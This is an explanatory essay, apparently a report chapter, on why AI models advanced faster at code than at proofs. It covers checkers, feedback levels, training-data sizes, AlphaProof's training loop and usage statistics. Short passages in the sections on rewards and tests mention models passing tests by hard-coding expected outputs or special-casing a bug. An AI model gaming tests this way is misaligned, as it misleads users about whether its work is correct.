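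Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that models make more mistakes once their earlier mistakes are in the text they are working from, though reasoning at length before answering reduces the effect. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that reasoning models made far fewer errors than other models but were still vulnerable to their own earlier errors. Neither result changes the chance that an argument is entirely correct, because a single error is enough to make it incorrect. But they do mean that a checker that corrects one error can also prevent later ones.

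The models in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty* handled earlier mistakes better in the code task than in most of the other tasks. This is some evidence that code itself tolerates errors, independently of its checkers, but it comes from only one task.

### The Curry–Howard correspondence

A computer can fully check a formal proof, so the calculation suggests that models should have done well at formal proof early. The Curry–Howard correspondence suggests the same, because it treats proofs as programs.

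Programming languages sort values into types, such as numbers, text and functions from one type to another. Philip Wadler's *Propositions as Types* (2015) explains how logic matches this system. Each proposition corresponds to a type, and each proof of it corresponds to a program of that type. A proof of "A and B" consists of a proof of A and a proof of B, so it corresponds to a pair of values. A proof of "A implies B" turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so it corresponds to a function. For instance, a function that takes a pair and swaps its members proves that "A and B" implies "B and A". The logician Haskell Curry noticed part of this correspondence in 1934, and William Howard extended it in a manuscript he circulated in 1969.

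Proof assistants such as Lean use this idea. The user states a theorem as a type and writes a program, and Lean checks whether the program has that type. If it does, the theorem is proved.

Everyday programs use much weaker types. The leap-year program's type specifies only that it takes a number and returns yes or no. A program that answers yes for every year has the same type, so a compiler accepts both. Lean's types can express the full rule for leap years, and a program of that type would have to be right. The correspondence holds, but it matches proofs with a kind of program that hardly anyone writes. A model writing Python therefore has to satisfy a far less demanding checker than one writing Lean.

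### Partial success in code, all or nothing in proof

In a January 2026 review, Asperti and colleagues argue that more data would not close the gap. They base this on how errors behave in code and in formal proof, not on an experiment that varies the amount of data.

A program can partly work. If it passes seven tests out of ten, the three failures help locate the mistakes. Many mistakes can be fixed without changing the rest of the program, and there are many correct ways to write the same program. A model or a search procedure can therefore improve a program gradually. Asperti and colleagues give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found faster ways to multiply matrices through a series of small changes, each of which it could run and score.

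People usually build a formal proof from tactics, which are commands that transform what remains to be proved. A tactic might split a goal into two cases, which the proof assistant then lists as new goals. According to Asperti and colleagues, one wrong tactic can leave goals unrelated to the intended argument. The repair may require a new strategy, and the failure gives little hint of what that should be. No proof is 70% valid in the way that a program can pass 70% of its tests. They also point out that a program exists to do something, so even a bad one produces output to learn from, whereas a proof exists only to show that a statement is true.

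Checking a proof only at the end is workable for a short proof but takes far too much work for a long one. Zhao and colleagues calculate the expected work when a perfect checker examines every k steps and the model redoes the whole stretch after a rejection. If each step has a 2% chance of error and a check takes as much work as a step, a 50-step proof is expected to take the work of about 140 steps when checked only at the end, and about 66 when checked every five steps. For a 300-step proof, the figures are about 129,000 and 400.

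Mathematicians avoid this by breaking a long proof into lemmas, which a proof assistant can check one at a time. Asperti and colleagues describe a similar experiment, in which the language model Codex turned informal proofs into formal sketches that set out the main steps and left gaps for automatic provers to try to fill. This method solved 39.9% of 244 competition-style problems, compared with 20.9% for a standard automatic prover without sketches. They conclude that putting mathematics into formal language need not be "an all-or-nothing task". That weakens their contrast with code, because a sketch with eight of its ten gaps filled is much like a program that passes eight of its ten tests.

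Asperti and colleagues cite estimates that a formal proof is 5 to 10 times as long as the version for human readers. If a 50-step argument became 250 formal steps, and a model still got each step wrong 2% of the time, then without a checker it would get the whole proof right less than once in 100 tries. In practice every formal proof has a checker, so the extra length takes more time and computing without making the result less reliable.

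Asperti and colleagues' argument also covers only part of the gap. They think informal mathematics suits language models better than formal mathematics does, because models have read so much of it and because readers can fill in skipped steps. Hamkins and Buzzard, however, complained about informal proofs and trusted Lean. The argument explains why models wrote Python before Lean, but not why their informal proofs failed. The obvious candidate for explaining that failure is the lack of an automatic checker.

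### Zhao's five levels of feedback

Zhao, in *Why Code, Why Now*, agrees that feedback matters more than data, and tries to identify which tasks have good feedback. He points to three properties of code. Its grammar is strict, so every valid program in the training data is a precise example of the rules, while an English sentence can break the rules and still make sense. Its errors can be located. A type error, for example, points to a particular line. Its parts also combine predictably, so a sorting function gives the same result in a web server as in a data pipeline.

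Zhao contrasts the compiler, which rejects code that only looks right, with image recognition. An image classifier can learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them, since nothing forces it to rely on the animal itself.

He then sorts learning tasks into five levels according to the feedback available.

| Level | Feedback | What the learner can find out | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing that separates right answers from wrong ones | Deciding whether any given program will ever stop |
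| 1 | Adversarial | Something, but the target shifts in response | Gaming a ranking algorithm |
| 2 | Noisy | The truth on average, after many examples | Spam detection |
| 3 | Indirect | That an answer is wrong, but never that it is right | Program testing |
| 4 | Direct | At once, whether an answer is right or wrong | Compilation, checking a formal proof |

Testing is at level 3 because a failed test proves that a program is wrong, but a program that passes a test can still have errors elsewhere, as with the leap-year program. Code generation as a whole involves two levels, since the compiler directly checks a program's form and the tests give indirect evidence about what it does.

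Zhao grades methods of checking by how far one can trust an acceptance. Formal proof checking therefore ranks above program testing, and Zhao predicts that larger models should make steady progress on proving theorems in Lean. Asperti and colleagues regard formal proof as the hardest of the three fields, but they are asking how much a rejection helps the model improve.

The formula from the worked example shows how both can be right. Suppose a model gets some kind of step wrong nine times in ten. With a complete checker, it needs an average of ten attempts per step, or 500 for a 50-step proof, but the finished proof is correct. With a checker that catches 90% of errors, 47% of the accepted steps would be wrong. A complete checker can therefore make up for a weak model as long as the model has some chance at every step, but an imperfect checker gives reliable results only if the model is already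 good.

Poor feedback thus means that formal proof takes a lot of computing, so it should catch up as models improve and computing gets cheaper. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is what one would expect from Zhao's ranking, and it fits Asperti and colleagues' closing judgement that none of the obstacles "appears fundamental". Zhao's paper is less consistent, since it also states that language models "cannot prove mathematical theorems" because theorems demand logical certainty. That may be true of a model working alone. When a proof assistant checks the model's work, the proof assistant provides the certainty and the model only has to find the proof.

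Zhao also argues that the amount of code available does not fully explain the difference. There is even more ordinary prose than code, yet models have improved more reliably at code than at structured reasoning in prose. He thinks the amount of data is connected to the ease of checking, because people can produce, filter and check code in bulk only because it is checkable. If so, abundant data is partly a result of good checking, and an experiment that adds data without adding checks tests only part of the explanation.

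### How a checker supplies reward

A checker can correct a finished model's work, and it can also be used to train one. In reinforcement learning on code, a model might write 16 versions of a function, and a program runs the tests on each. If three versions pass, training makes those three more likely and the other 13 less likely. Training repeats this on thousands of other tasks. The reward can also come from a proof assistant or from a program that compares a final answer with the correct one.

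The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) argues in *Verifiability* that whether a task can be checked automatically is the main predictor of how well AI will do it. He writes that a model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and have them scored by an automatic process. In his summary, older software automated what people could specify, while the new kind automates what they can verify. In his review of 2025, excerpted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), he calls training on automatically checkable rewards the major new stage of that year and credits it with teaching models to break problems into intermediate steps.

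Karpathy puts mathematics next to code among the tasks that improve fast, and The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that he still grouped the two in 2026. On his account, the important distinction is between tasks with checkable answers and tasks without them, and mathematics includes both. A problem with a numerical answer meets all three of his conditions, and so does a proof in Lean. An informal proof fails the last one, because an expert has to read it. This may help explain why GPT-5.4 did so much better on the short answers in IMProofBench than on the full proofs, since a model can earn the reward for a correct number with a poor argument.

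A model also has to succeed occasionally to learn from practice. If all 16 attempts at a task fail, nothing distinguishes the better ones, and the model learns nothing from the task. This was a serious problem in research mathematics as long as models almost never solved a research question. It is less of a problem in programming, because programmers can supply tasks of every size and tests can give partial credit. Zhao is more skeptical of tests as a source of reward. He points out that a single pass or fail does not show what went wrong, and that a model can pass by hard-coding the expected outputs. In his view, the successes of reinforcement learning depend on pretraining, which has already shown the model the right next token billions of times.

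Training against a checker also requires someone to build the checker. A commentary from O'Reilly welcomes Karpathy's emphasis on checking but warns that building the checks might be harder than training the models. It gives the example of an AI-written biography of the programmer Tim Bray, which contained subtle errors that only Bray would have spotted. Long informal proofs are similarly hard to check, since perhaps a dozen people can judge a specialised one. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was rumoured to have a "universal verifier" that would extend this kind of training to every field, but The Decoder noted in 2026 that nothing concrete had come of the rumours.

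### Whether tests measure what people want

Michael Timbs argues in *Why Software Is Not an Easily Verifiable Domain* that software is harder to verify than enthusiasts for checking believe. Tools can check whether a program meets its specification, but he thinks the hard part of the job is deciding what the specification should be. If a product manager asks that "users should be able to save", a programmer has to decide what happens when the user is offline, how long the program keeps retrying, and which version to keep when two people edit the same document. Hardly anyone writes these decisions down in advance, and programmers discover many of them only while building the program.

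Training on tests could make this worse, because a model that learns to pass them will do so in the easiest way. Timbs imagines a bug fix that adds a special case for user number 543. The tests pass, but the cause of the bug is still there. He accepts that better tests and formal specifications help, but whoever writes them has to make the decisions first.

The York team found that weak tests had let through many wrong or incomplete patches, which supports Timbs's objection. So c is well below 1 for real software, but nobody knows how far below, because it depends on requirements that no one has written down. His objection is weaker for small, familiar jobs. A request for a program that renames photographs leaves few decisions open, and the user can quickly see whether it worked. Timbs himself expects a large market for such cheap, disposable programs. He has shown that tests are a poor measure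 of large systems, but they could still be an excellent way to train a model to write short functions.

In mathematics, by contrast, the specification usually comes first, because someone who sets out to prove a conjecture already has its exact statement. For a formal proof, a person or a model still has to translate that statement into Lean, and Asperti and colleagues warn that a translation can pass the proof assistant's checks while meaning something different from the original. But this leaves little to check by hand. Anyone who trusts Lean can ignore nearly all of the 17 million lines in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and read only the statement at the end and the definitions it relies on. To check a program for saving documents as thoroughly, someone would first have to settle all of Timbs's questions and write down the answers.

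## Counts of training data and experiments that vary it

The premise about abundant data is the easiest of the four to measure. Developers publish the sizes of their training collections, so anyone can compare the amounts of code and mathematics. Researchers can also test models on the same problem in two programming languages, one common in the training data and one rare.

### Code, mathematical text and Lean in tokens

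The Stack v2, a 2024 collection of public code, began as 67.5 terabytes of raw files. Its makers cleaned and filtered these files and added related material, such as pull requests (proposed changes to a project, with the discussion around them). The resulting training set was about 3 terabytes, or more than 900 billion tokens, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024).

Counts of mathematical text vary widely between collections. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) counts 13.4 billion tokens in OpenWebMath, a 2023 collection of web pages that contain mathematics. Proof-Pile-2, also from 2023, adds scientific papers and mathematical code, for a total of about 55 billion. *MegaMath* (2025) has 371 billion tokens of web pages, code and synthetic text.

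The 28-fold growth in mathematical text collections over two years came partly from gathering text that already existed. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open model trained on MegaMath, explains that MegaMath's web pages come from 99 snapshots of the web between 2014 and 2024, so much of the text was already online when the smaller collections came out. Synthetic text also adds to the totals. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small mathematical model whose training mixture has 346 billion tokens. Web pages make up 35% of it, but about 40% of that part is synthetic rewrites, leaving roughly 73 billion tokens of original web text.

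For formal proof, the main source is Mathlib, the shared library in which Lean's users define mathematical concepts and prove theorems. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) reports that it contains 2.36 million lines and 254,173 theorems, definitions and other declarations. If a line averages 50 bytes, then at 3.3 bytes per token Mathlib has about 35 million tokens. Lean's mathematical symbols may push the true figure up, but even 100 bytes a line would give only about 70 million.

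| Collection | Contents | Tokens | The Stack v2 is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v2 (cleaned) | Public code and related material | 900 billion | 1 |
| MegaMath | Mathematical web pages, code, synthetic text | 371 billion | 2.4 |
| Proof-Pile-2 | Mathematical web pages, papers, code | 55 billion | 16 |
| OpenWebMath | Mathematical web pages | 13.4 billion | 67 |
| Mathlib | Formal definitions and proofs | about 35 million | about 25,000 |

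Scarce training data is therefore a plausible reason why models struggled with Lean. It is a much weaker explanation for informal proof, since by 2025 developers could train a model on hundreds of billions of tokens of mathematics. Much of that text is probably school and undergraduate material, so the amount of research mathematics is well below the total.

### What the counts leave out

A software project usually keeps comments that explain the code, tests that check it, and a dated record of every change. SWE-bench takes its tasks from these records. Training on such material shows a model how a wrong program was corrected, while a published proof shows only the final version.

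Frieder, Bayer and colleagues (2024), in *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, think this omission holds models back. They list steps that mathematicians take towards a theorem but rarely write down, such as guessing at intermediate results, looking for counterexamples and analogies with other theorems, and choosing good definitions. At the end of 2024, they wrote that no data sets described these steps.

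They want more of what the mathematician George Pólya called a "motivated proof" in 1949, in which the reader can see why anyone would think of each step. The usual solution to Vatter's first-year problem splits the list into neighbouring pairs without explaining where the idea came from. A motivated version might begin by looking for three numbers from 1 to 5 with no relatively prime pair. Only 2 and 4 share a divisor greater than 1, so any three of the numbers include a relatively prime pair. Trying a few larger cases then suggests looking at neighbours.

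Frieder and colleagues make this argument without an experiment, and they accept that collections of finished proofs are justified if the only aim is to find proofs. Code repositories have gaps too, because, as Timbs pointed out, programmers seldom write down the decisions behind a program. Reinforcement learning has supplied some of the missing record, because a model that attempts thousands of problems produces its own failed attempts.

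### The same problems in common and rare languages

*MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) varies the programming language while keeping the problems fixed. It uses 18 translators, each about 200 lines long, to convert HumanEval and a second set of short Python problems into 18 other languages. Each translator only has to convert the function's first line, description and tests, because the model writes the rest.

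Codex solved 45.9% of the HumanEval problems in Python and did about equally well in JavaScript, C++, Scala and TypeScript. All three models in the study did best in the most common languages, as the premise predicts. But Codex scored above 40% in Lua, which accounts for only 0.2% of activity on GitHub. OpenAI had not published Codex's training data, so Cassano and colleagues used general measures of popularity to estimate how much of each language it contained. The way they presented a problem also affected the scores. Leaving out the names of a function's arguments lowered Codex's score in Perl by 8 points, a drop that has little to do with training data.

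Models can transfer what they know from one programming language to another. *StarCoder* (2023) reports good results in Swift from a model whose training set included no Swift. That makes it hard to find a language that is truly new to a model. *CangjieBench* (2026) notes that languages such as Lua and R, which researchers often treat as rare, have long histories and still appear in training data.

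In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) therefore added two very new languages, Gleam and MoonBit. They translated the same problems into nine languages and ran each model ten times on each problem. The table shows how often two of OpenAI's older models solved the 227 problems in the hardest set, beside the number of public GitHub repositories in each language in July 2025.

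| Language | Repositories | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 78% | 89% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59% | 86% |
| R | 981,000 | 55% | 80% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65% | 69% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 54% | 84% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52% | 73% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32% | 52% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1% | 0.2% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9% | 1.1% |

Haskell has about 140 times fewer repositories than Python, yet o3-mini scored only 5 points lower in it. Gleam has an eighth as many repositories as Racket, and scores fall to almost nothing in it. The real drop in data was steeper, because both models' training data ends in October 2023 and only 560 Gleam repositories existed before March 2024. Even so, scores seem to depend on a threshold more than they rise steadily with data, with further examples adding little once a model has seen enough of a language.

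Below the threshold, models failed mostly because they didn't know the language's syntax. About two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors, as were 90% of o3-mini's failures in Gleam. In the other languages the share was typically below 10%, with Java the main exception. The models could solve most of the same problems in Python, so they presumably knew what the program should do but couldn't write it in Gleam or MoonBit.

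### Adding text to an existing model

Giagnorio and colleagues also tried to teach models the two new languages. They collected about 28 million tokens of Gleam and 14 million of MoonBit, including the official documentation, and continued pretraining two of Alibaba's open Qwen models on this text. Scores on the hardest problems rose from under 1% to about 15%.

Further pretraining can damage a model's ability to follow instructions, so the team trained the base version, which had not yet learned to follow them. They then subtracted the original base version's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from those of the instruction-following version and added the difference to the newly trained model. This brought the score above 25%, not far below the 28% and 33% that two related Qwen models scored in Racket. A few tens of millions of tokens can therefore greatly improve a model that already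 knows other programming languages.

Lean, like Gleam, had little training data. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) reports that Mathlib had 1.9 million lines in August 2025. By the same conversion, that is about 28 million tokens, about the same size as the Gleam collection, though models could also find some Lean outside Mathlib. If models learned only by reading, one would have expected them to write Lean rather badly.

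Google's Minerva was an early test of whether more training data improves informal mathematics. In 2022, researchers made Minerva by training PaLM, a general language model, on roughly 38 billion more tokens from mathematical web pages and papers. The score on MATH, a set of competition exercises with short answers, rose from 8.8% to 33.6%. The models differ only in this extra training, so the added text helped. But MATH grades only final answers, so the higher score is weak evidence of the ability to write proofs.

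Asperti and colleagues contrast Minerva, which learned from worked solutions by people, with DeepSeek-R1, which learned mainly through reinforcement learning. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest much harder than school exercises. The two started from different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method, but it does show that developers had found another way to improve a model without giving it more worked solutions.

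### Running code instead of reading it

Sharma and Chopra (2026) deliberately chose five programming languages that hardly anyone uses for *EsoLang-Bench*. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, which move along a tape of numbers and change them one unit at a time, and a Shakespeare program reads like a play. GitHub has 340 to 60,000 times as many repositories for Python as for these languages, depending on the language. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11% in any of the five languages.

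These languages are difficult by design as well as rare, so missing data alone can't explain the collapse. Showing a model three solved programs raised its score by less than one point on average. GPT-5.4 solved only 6% of the Brainfuck problems even when it could run its code and revise it up to five times.

In the same team's follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), models could edit files, run code any number of times and reuse earlier work. GPT-5.4 solved 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, although training data for Brainfuck was as scarce as before, and it averaged 99.7% across four of the languages.

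GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did this mostly by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, then testing the output. On one problem, Opus first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every hidden test. When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, the number of problems solved fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus.

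The models still relied on abundant data about Python. A familiar language and an interpreter to run the code made up for nearly all the missing Brainfuck data. A model can likewise work out a proof in ordinary mathematical prose and then translate it into Lean, which reports any errors.

Weaker models could not do this on their own. Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified, within three points of Opus, but averaged 11.3% on the unfamiliar languages, against 86.9% for Opus. Written advice on the generator method did not help Sonnet 4.6, a smaller Anthropic model, which still solved only 12 Brainfuck problems. It solved 64 when given a library of working Python helper functions that contained no solutions to the test problems. Abundant data seems to matter most for models that can't yet build their own tools.

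### Manufactured training data

Developers now generate much of their training text with other models. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* lists synthetic mathematics collections, three of which total about 16 billion tokens, more than OpenWebMath. Unchecked synthetic text can repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote it. A checker lets developers discard the bad output and train on the rest.

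For code, the checker is usually a set of tests. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes MultiPL-T, which translates Python code into rarer languages and trains models on the translations, with significant gains. MultiPL-T has a model write tests for each Python function and keeps only the translations that pass them. This filter is only as good as the tests, and the York team's study of SWE-bench showed how much tests can miss.

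Formal proof has a better checker, so the same method should work better there. OpenAI built an early version in 2022. It gave a model formal statements of widely varying difficulty, without proofs, and trained it on the proofs it found, so that the model gradually proved harder statements. The model solved 36.6% of miniF2F, a set of formal problems mostly from high-school competitions. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof extended the method to millions of problems.

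### AlphaProof's training loop

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof was trained. AlphaProof's network has 3 billion weights, which is small by current standards. It first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, going through them some 50 times. It then learned from about 300,000 steps in Mathlib's proofs, each pairing the goals that remained at that point with the tactic the human author used. These tactics total only about 5 million tokens.

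To see how the main loop works, take a simple exercise: show that the sum of two odd numbers is even.

1. Translation. A version of Google's Gemini model writes several Lean statements of the exercise. Suppose that one is correct and another forgets to say that the second number is odd. Both go into the pool. In this way about 1 million problems became about 80 million formal statements.

2. Assignment. A scheduling program picks a statement and decides at random whether the network should try to prove it or disprove it. It favours new statements and those that the network solves only some of the time, and allows more computing after a failure.

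3. Search. The network proposes tactics, and Lean runs each one and returns the goals that remain. For the correct statement, the network might write the numbers as 2k+1 and 2m+1, then offer k+m+1 as half their sum, and finish with a tactic for routine algebra. The faulty statement has no proof, so attempts to prove it run out of time. An attempt to disprove it succeeds with the numbers 1 and 2, whose sum is 3.

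4. Checking. Lean checks the finished proof or disproof. The system discards every failed attempt, and the network learns nothing from it.

5. Learning. The three-tactic proof yields three training examples. Training adjusts the network towards the successful tactic at each point and towards the right estimate of how many tactics remain. Nine-tenths of the examples come from AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs, and the rest from Mathlib.

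6. Repetition. The improved network goes back to step 2, where it can now solve some statements that had defeated it.

Translation errors do little harm here. The translator got only 60% of a sample of 50 olympiad problems right at the first attempt, but a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement, and Lean can check a proof of it. This tolerance for errors is unusual, since a mistranslated unit test, for example, would reward wrong code.

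Translation in this loop took about 100,000 TPU days (a TPU day is one of Google's own AI chips running for a day), and the main training took about 80,000. The network started with human-written proofs from Mathlib. By the end, it could solve around 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with a short search of 300 steps. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far longer searches.

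For each very hard problem, AlphaProof also trains on hundreds of thousands of variants of that problem written by Gemini, such as special cases and generalisations. It proved three of the 2024 olympiad problems this way, after two or three days on each. With the same method, it solved 56.1% of a set of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, using an average of 500 TPU days per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model that also trains on whether Lean accepts its proofs, solved 5.3% of the set, though with much less computing.

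AlphaProof still needed people's work, including the million informal problems and the 300 billion tokens of pretraining, but it no longer needed a large supply of human proofs in Lean. The table of corpus sizes therefore overstates the disadvantage of formal proof, since a developer with enough computing power can make up for a gap of 25,000 to 1.

### Where human text still runs short

Informal research proofs are harder to generate as training data because they have no quick and reliable checker. A model that works in prose therefore depends more on what mathematicians have published, but the second round of First Proof showed that it depends on this only partly.

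Formal proof is instead short of accurate translations and library support in some fields. AlphaProof's translator got 81% of the sample's algebra problems right but only 33% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Even with its most compute-intensive method, AlphaProof solved 73% of past olympiad problems in algebra and 20% in combinatorics. Combinatorics may be harder, but poor translations probably contributed to the gap. The team left out olympiad geometry because Mathlib did not support it well enough. Hubert and colleagues expect research to be harder still, because competition problems use a fixed stock of concepts while research keeps adding new ones.

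*Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) argues that Mathlib lacks many of the definitions and theorems that research needs, and that it grows only at a steady rate because people review every addition. Lean text itself is no longer scarce. Ilin's archive of finished projects from elsewhere holds 3.2 million lines from 211 projects, of which people wrote 70, AI wrote 102, and both contributed to 39. Tau Ceti, a library written by AI systems, has 6.5 million lines, nearly three times as many as Mathlib.

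Much of the new text is harder to build on, however. Asher and Pellegrino compared four AI-generated libraries with Mathlib and two smaller libraries that people review. The AI-generated proofs contained between 0.81 and 3.22 intermediate claims per theorem, against 0.21 to 0.64 in the others. Other proofs can't use these claims as they could use separate lemmas. The AI systems also marked 14 to 37% of their declarations as private, so other files can't use them, while people did so for at most 4%. Part of the difference comes from purpose, since the one-off proofs in the Mathlib community's separate archive also contain many intermediate claims, though they have few private declarations.

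Lean can't fill this gap because it checks proofs and can't determine whether a definition is useful or means what its author intended. Ilin's archive uses language models to judge this, and they approved most of the submissions they reviewed. Nobody has independently checked how often they were right.

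## How standard programming requests are

A large collection of code helps a model most when new requests resemble the code in it. The second premise is that they usually do, so there is a good chance that someone has already written code that would satisfy a randomly chosen programming request with small changes.

Nobody seems to have directly measured how standard programming requests are. That would take a large sample of requests and a way to search all existing code for an answer to each. But researchers have measured how often stretches of code recur between projects, and AI companies have published records of what people ask their models to do.

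### Repetition in code

Gabel and Su (2010), in *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code*, asked how much of a new project a programmer could finish by only copying and pasting from all existing code. To estimate this, they collected 420 million lines of C, C++ and Java from about 6,000 projects, most of them part of a Linux distribution, and checked how much of each project also appeared in the others.

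They split the code into tokens, which are names, numbers and symbols. Suppose one project contains `if ((path[dlen] == '/'))`, which has 11 tokens, and another contains `while (path[dlen] == '/')`. The two lines share 8 tokens in a row. If a match must be at least 6 tokens long, 8 of the 11 tokens count as found elsewhere, but if it must be at least 9, none do.

The table shows the share of the median project's code that Gabel and Su found in other projects, ignoring differences in variable and function names.

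| Length of match | Rough equivalent | C | C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 1 line | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| 20 tokens | 3 lines | 59.5% | 48.1% | 72.2% |
| 35 tokens | 5 lines | 14.8% | 9.8% | 23.0% |
| 77 tokens | 11 lines | 4.5% | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| 120 tokens | 18 lines | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.6% |

When names were ignored, almost every line of code also appeared elsewhere, but hardly any passage of eleven lines did. When the names had to match too, the share of code with a match 20 tokens long fell to between 3% and 10%. Gabel and Su left out copied files and the opening lines that load libraries, so most of the short matches probably arose without copying. A program that stitches photographs into panoramas had unusually little in common with the other projects, perhaps because its subject is so specialised.

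This supports the claim in *Why Code, Why Now* that the same idioms recur from project to project, though only for a few lines at a time. Matching text also misses some standard work. A script that renames photographs by date might be 15 lines long and share no more than three or four of them with any other script, even though thousands of people have written one that does the same job. To write such a script, a model has to put familiar lines together in a suitable order, which takes more than copying.

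### Bits per token

Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, compared the predictability of code and English. They used a very simple language model, which counts how often each token follows the few tokens before it and uses the counts to predict text that it has not seen. They scored the model in bits per token. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, that token costs −log₂ p bits. The score for a text of n tokens is the average cost:

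H = −(1/n) × (log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + ... + log₂ pₙ)

A token's surprisal is 0 bits if the model gave it probability 1, 1 bit if the probability was 1/2, and 2 bits if it was 1/4. Each further halving adds another bit.

A programmer who has typed `for(i=0;i<10` will very likely continue with `;i++){`, which is five tokens. If a model gives those tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2, encoding them takes 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 bits, or 1.2 bits per token. The next word of an English sentence is usually harder to guess. If the model gives the right word a probability of 1/256, encoding it takes 8 bits.

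Hindle and colleagues trained the model on nine-tenths of each collection and tested it on the rest. Its uncertainty was just under 8 bits per token for English and much lower for code from ten Java projects, at under 2 bits in some cases. Eight bits is the uncertainty of choosing among 256 equally likely tokens, and two bits is the uncertainty of choosing among four. They also built a tool that suggested the next token to a Java programmer. Its suggestions were right about half the time for tokens other than Java's keywords.

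Some of this regularity is specific to individual projects. A model trained on one Java project always predicted unseen code from that project better than code from the other nine, because each project has its own names and conventions. A request can therefore be standard within one company's software and unusual everywhere else. A model trained only on public code would have few examples of such a request until it was given the company's files.

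The English in the comparison came from two broad collections, one of them made up of books, and narrower English is easier to predict. Programmers' discussions on Stack Overflow, for example, are about as repetitive as code. Mathematical papers also use narrow, formulaic English, so they may be just as predictable. Predictable wording therefore probably can't explain why models did better at programming.

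### Copied files

Whole files recur as well. *DéjàVu* (Lopes, Maj and colleagues, 2017) examined 428 million files from 4.5 million GitHub projects, excluding projects that GitHub marks as copies of others. Only 85 million were distinct, so about four in five were extra copies. Many of the copies came from libraries that JavaScript projects had stored alongside their own code.

These copies are weak evidence that programming requests are standard. They show that programmers reuse code, but a programmer who can load a library doesn't need to ask a model to write one. Programmers still need code that connects libraries to each other and to a particular purpose, and that code is likely to be less standard than the libraries. All three studies also describe code from before 2018, when people wrote nearly all of it.

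### What people ask models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both use language models to sort samples of their users' requests. ChatGPT users seldom ask about code. Programming, mathematics and data analysis together fell from 13.5% of requests in July 2024 to 4.6% in September 2026, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). These figures come from OpenAI's latest files, which cover a million requests a month from adults with personal accounts.

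That fall probably reflects people switching tools. OpenAI thinks its coding agent, Codex, is drawing technical work away from ChatGPT, and the sample excludes both Codex and business accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) says the figures probably understate business and technical use.

Programming is a common use of Claude. Anthropic's Economic Index report of March 2026 found that tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's website, in one week of February. The June 2026 edition instead classified conversations by the main thing each one produced. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth of a sample that covered ordinary chats and Cowork, a version of Claude for longer office tasks.

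Anthropic's January 2026 report found over 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, and the ten most common, most of them related to coding, made up 24% of conversations. By February, the top ten's share had fallen to 19%, and almost every task in that sample had already appeared in an earlier one.

Ten tasks out of 3,000 account for about a fifth of all use, but the categories are so broad that requests in the same one may have very little in common. Correcting errors in software, for example, is one task, whether the error is a missing bracket or a fault that appears only when two users save a document at the same moment. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) uses even broader categories, with 165 activities for all the work that people do. These figures therefore can't show how many requests have a close match.

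Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks more closely at programming, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026.

| Main purpose of the session | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Fixing something broken | 26% |
| Writing new code | 25% |
| Operating software, such as installing or configuring it | 17% |
| Planning a change or exploring existing code | 14% |
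| Analysing data or writing documents | 13% |
| Testing code or directing other agents | 5% |

Only a quarter of the sessions were mainly for writing something new, the kind of request people usually have in mind when they call programming standard. Repairs, which depend on the particular program that is broken, fell from 33% of sessions to 19% over the seven months, while operating software grew from 14% to 21%.

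The users also did much of the less standard work themselves. On average, they made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished. Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change. When a user has already settled the approach, an unusual problem becomes a more ordinary request.

Users who knew the subject of their task succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if it met the user's goal and there was hard evidence of this, such as passing tests. Novices succeeded by this measure in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users with intermediate or greater expertise. A model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so the two ratings may not be fully independent.

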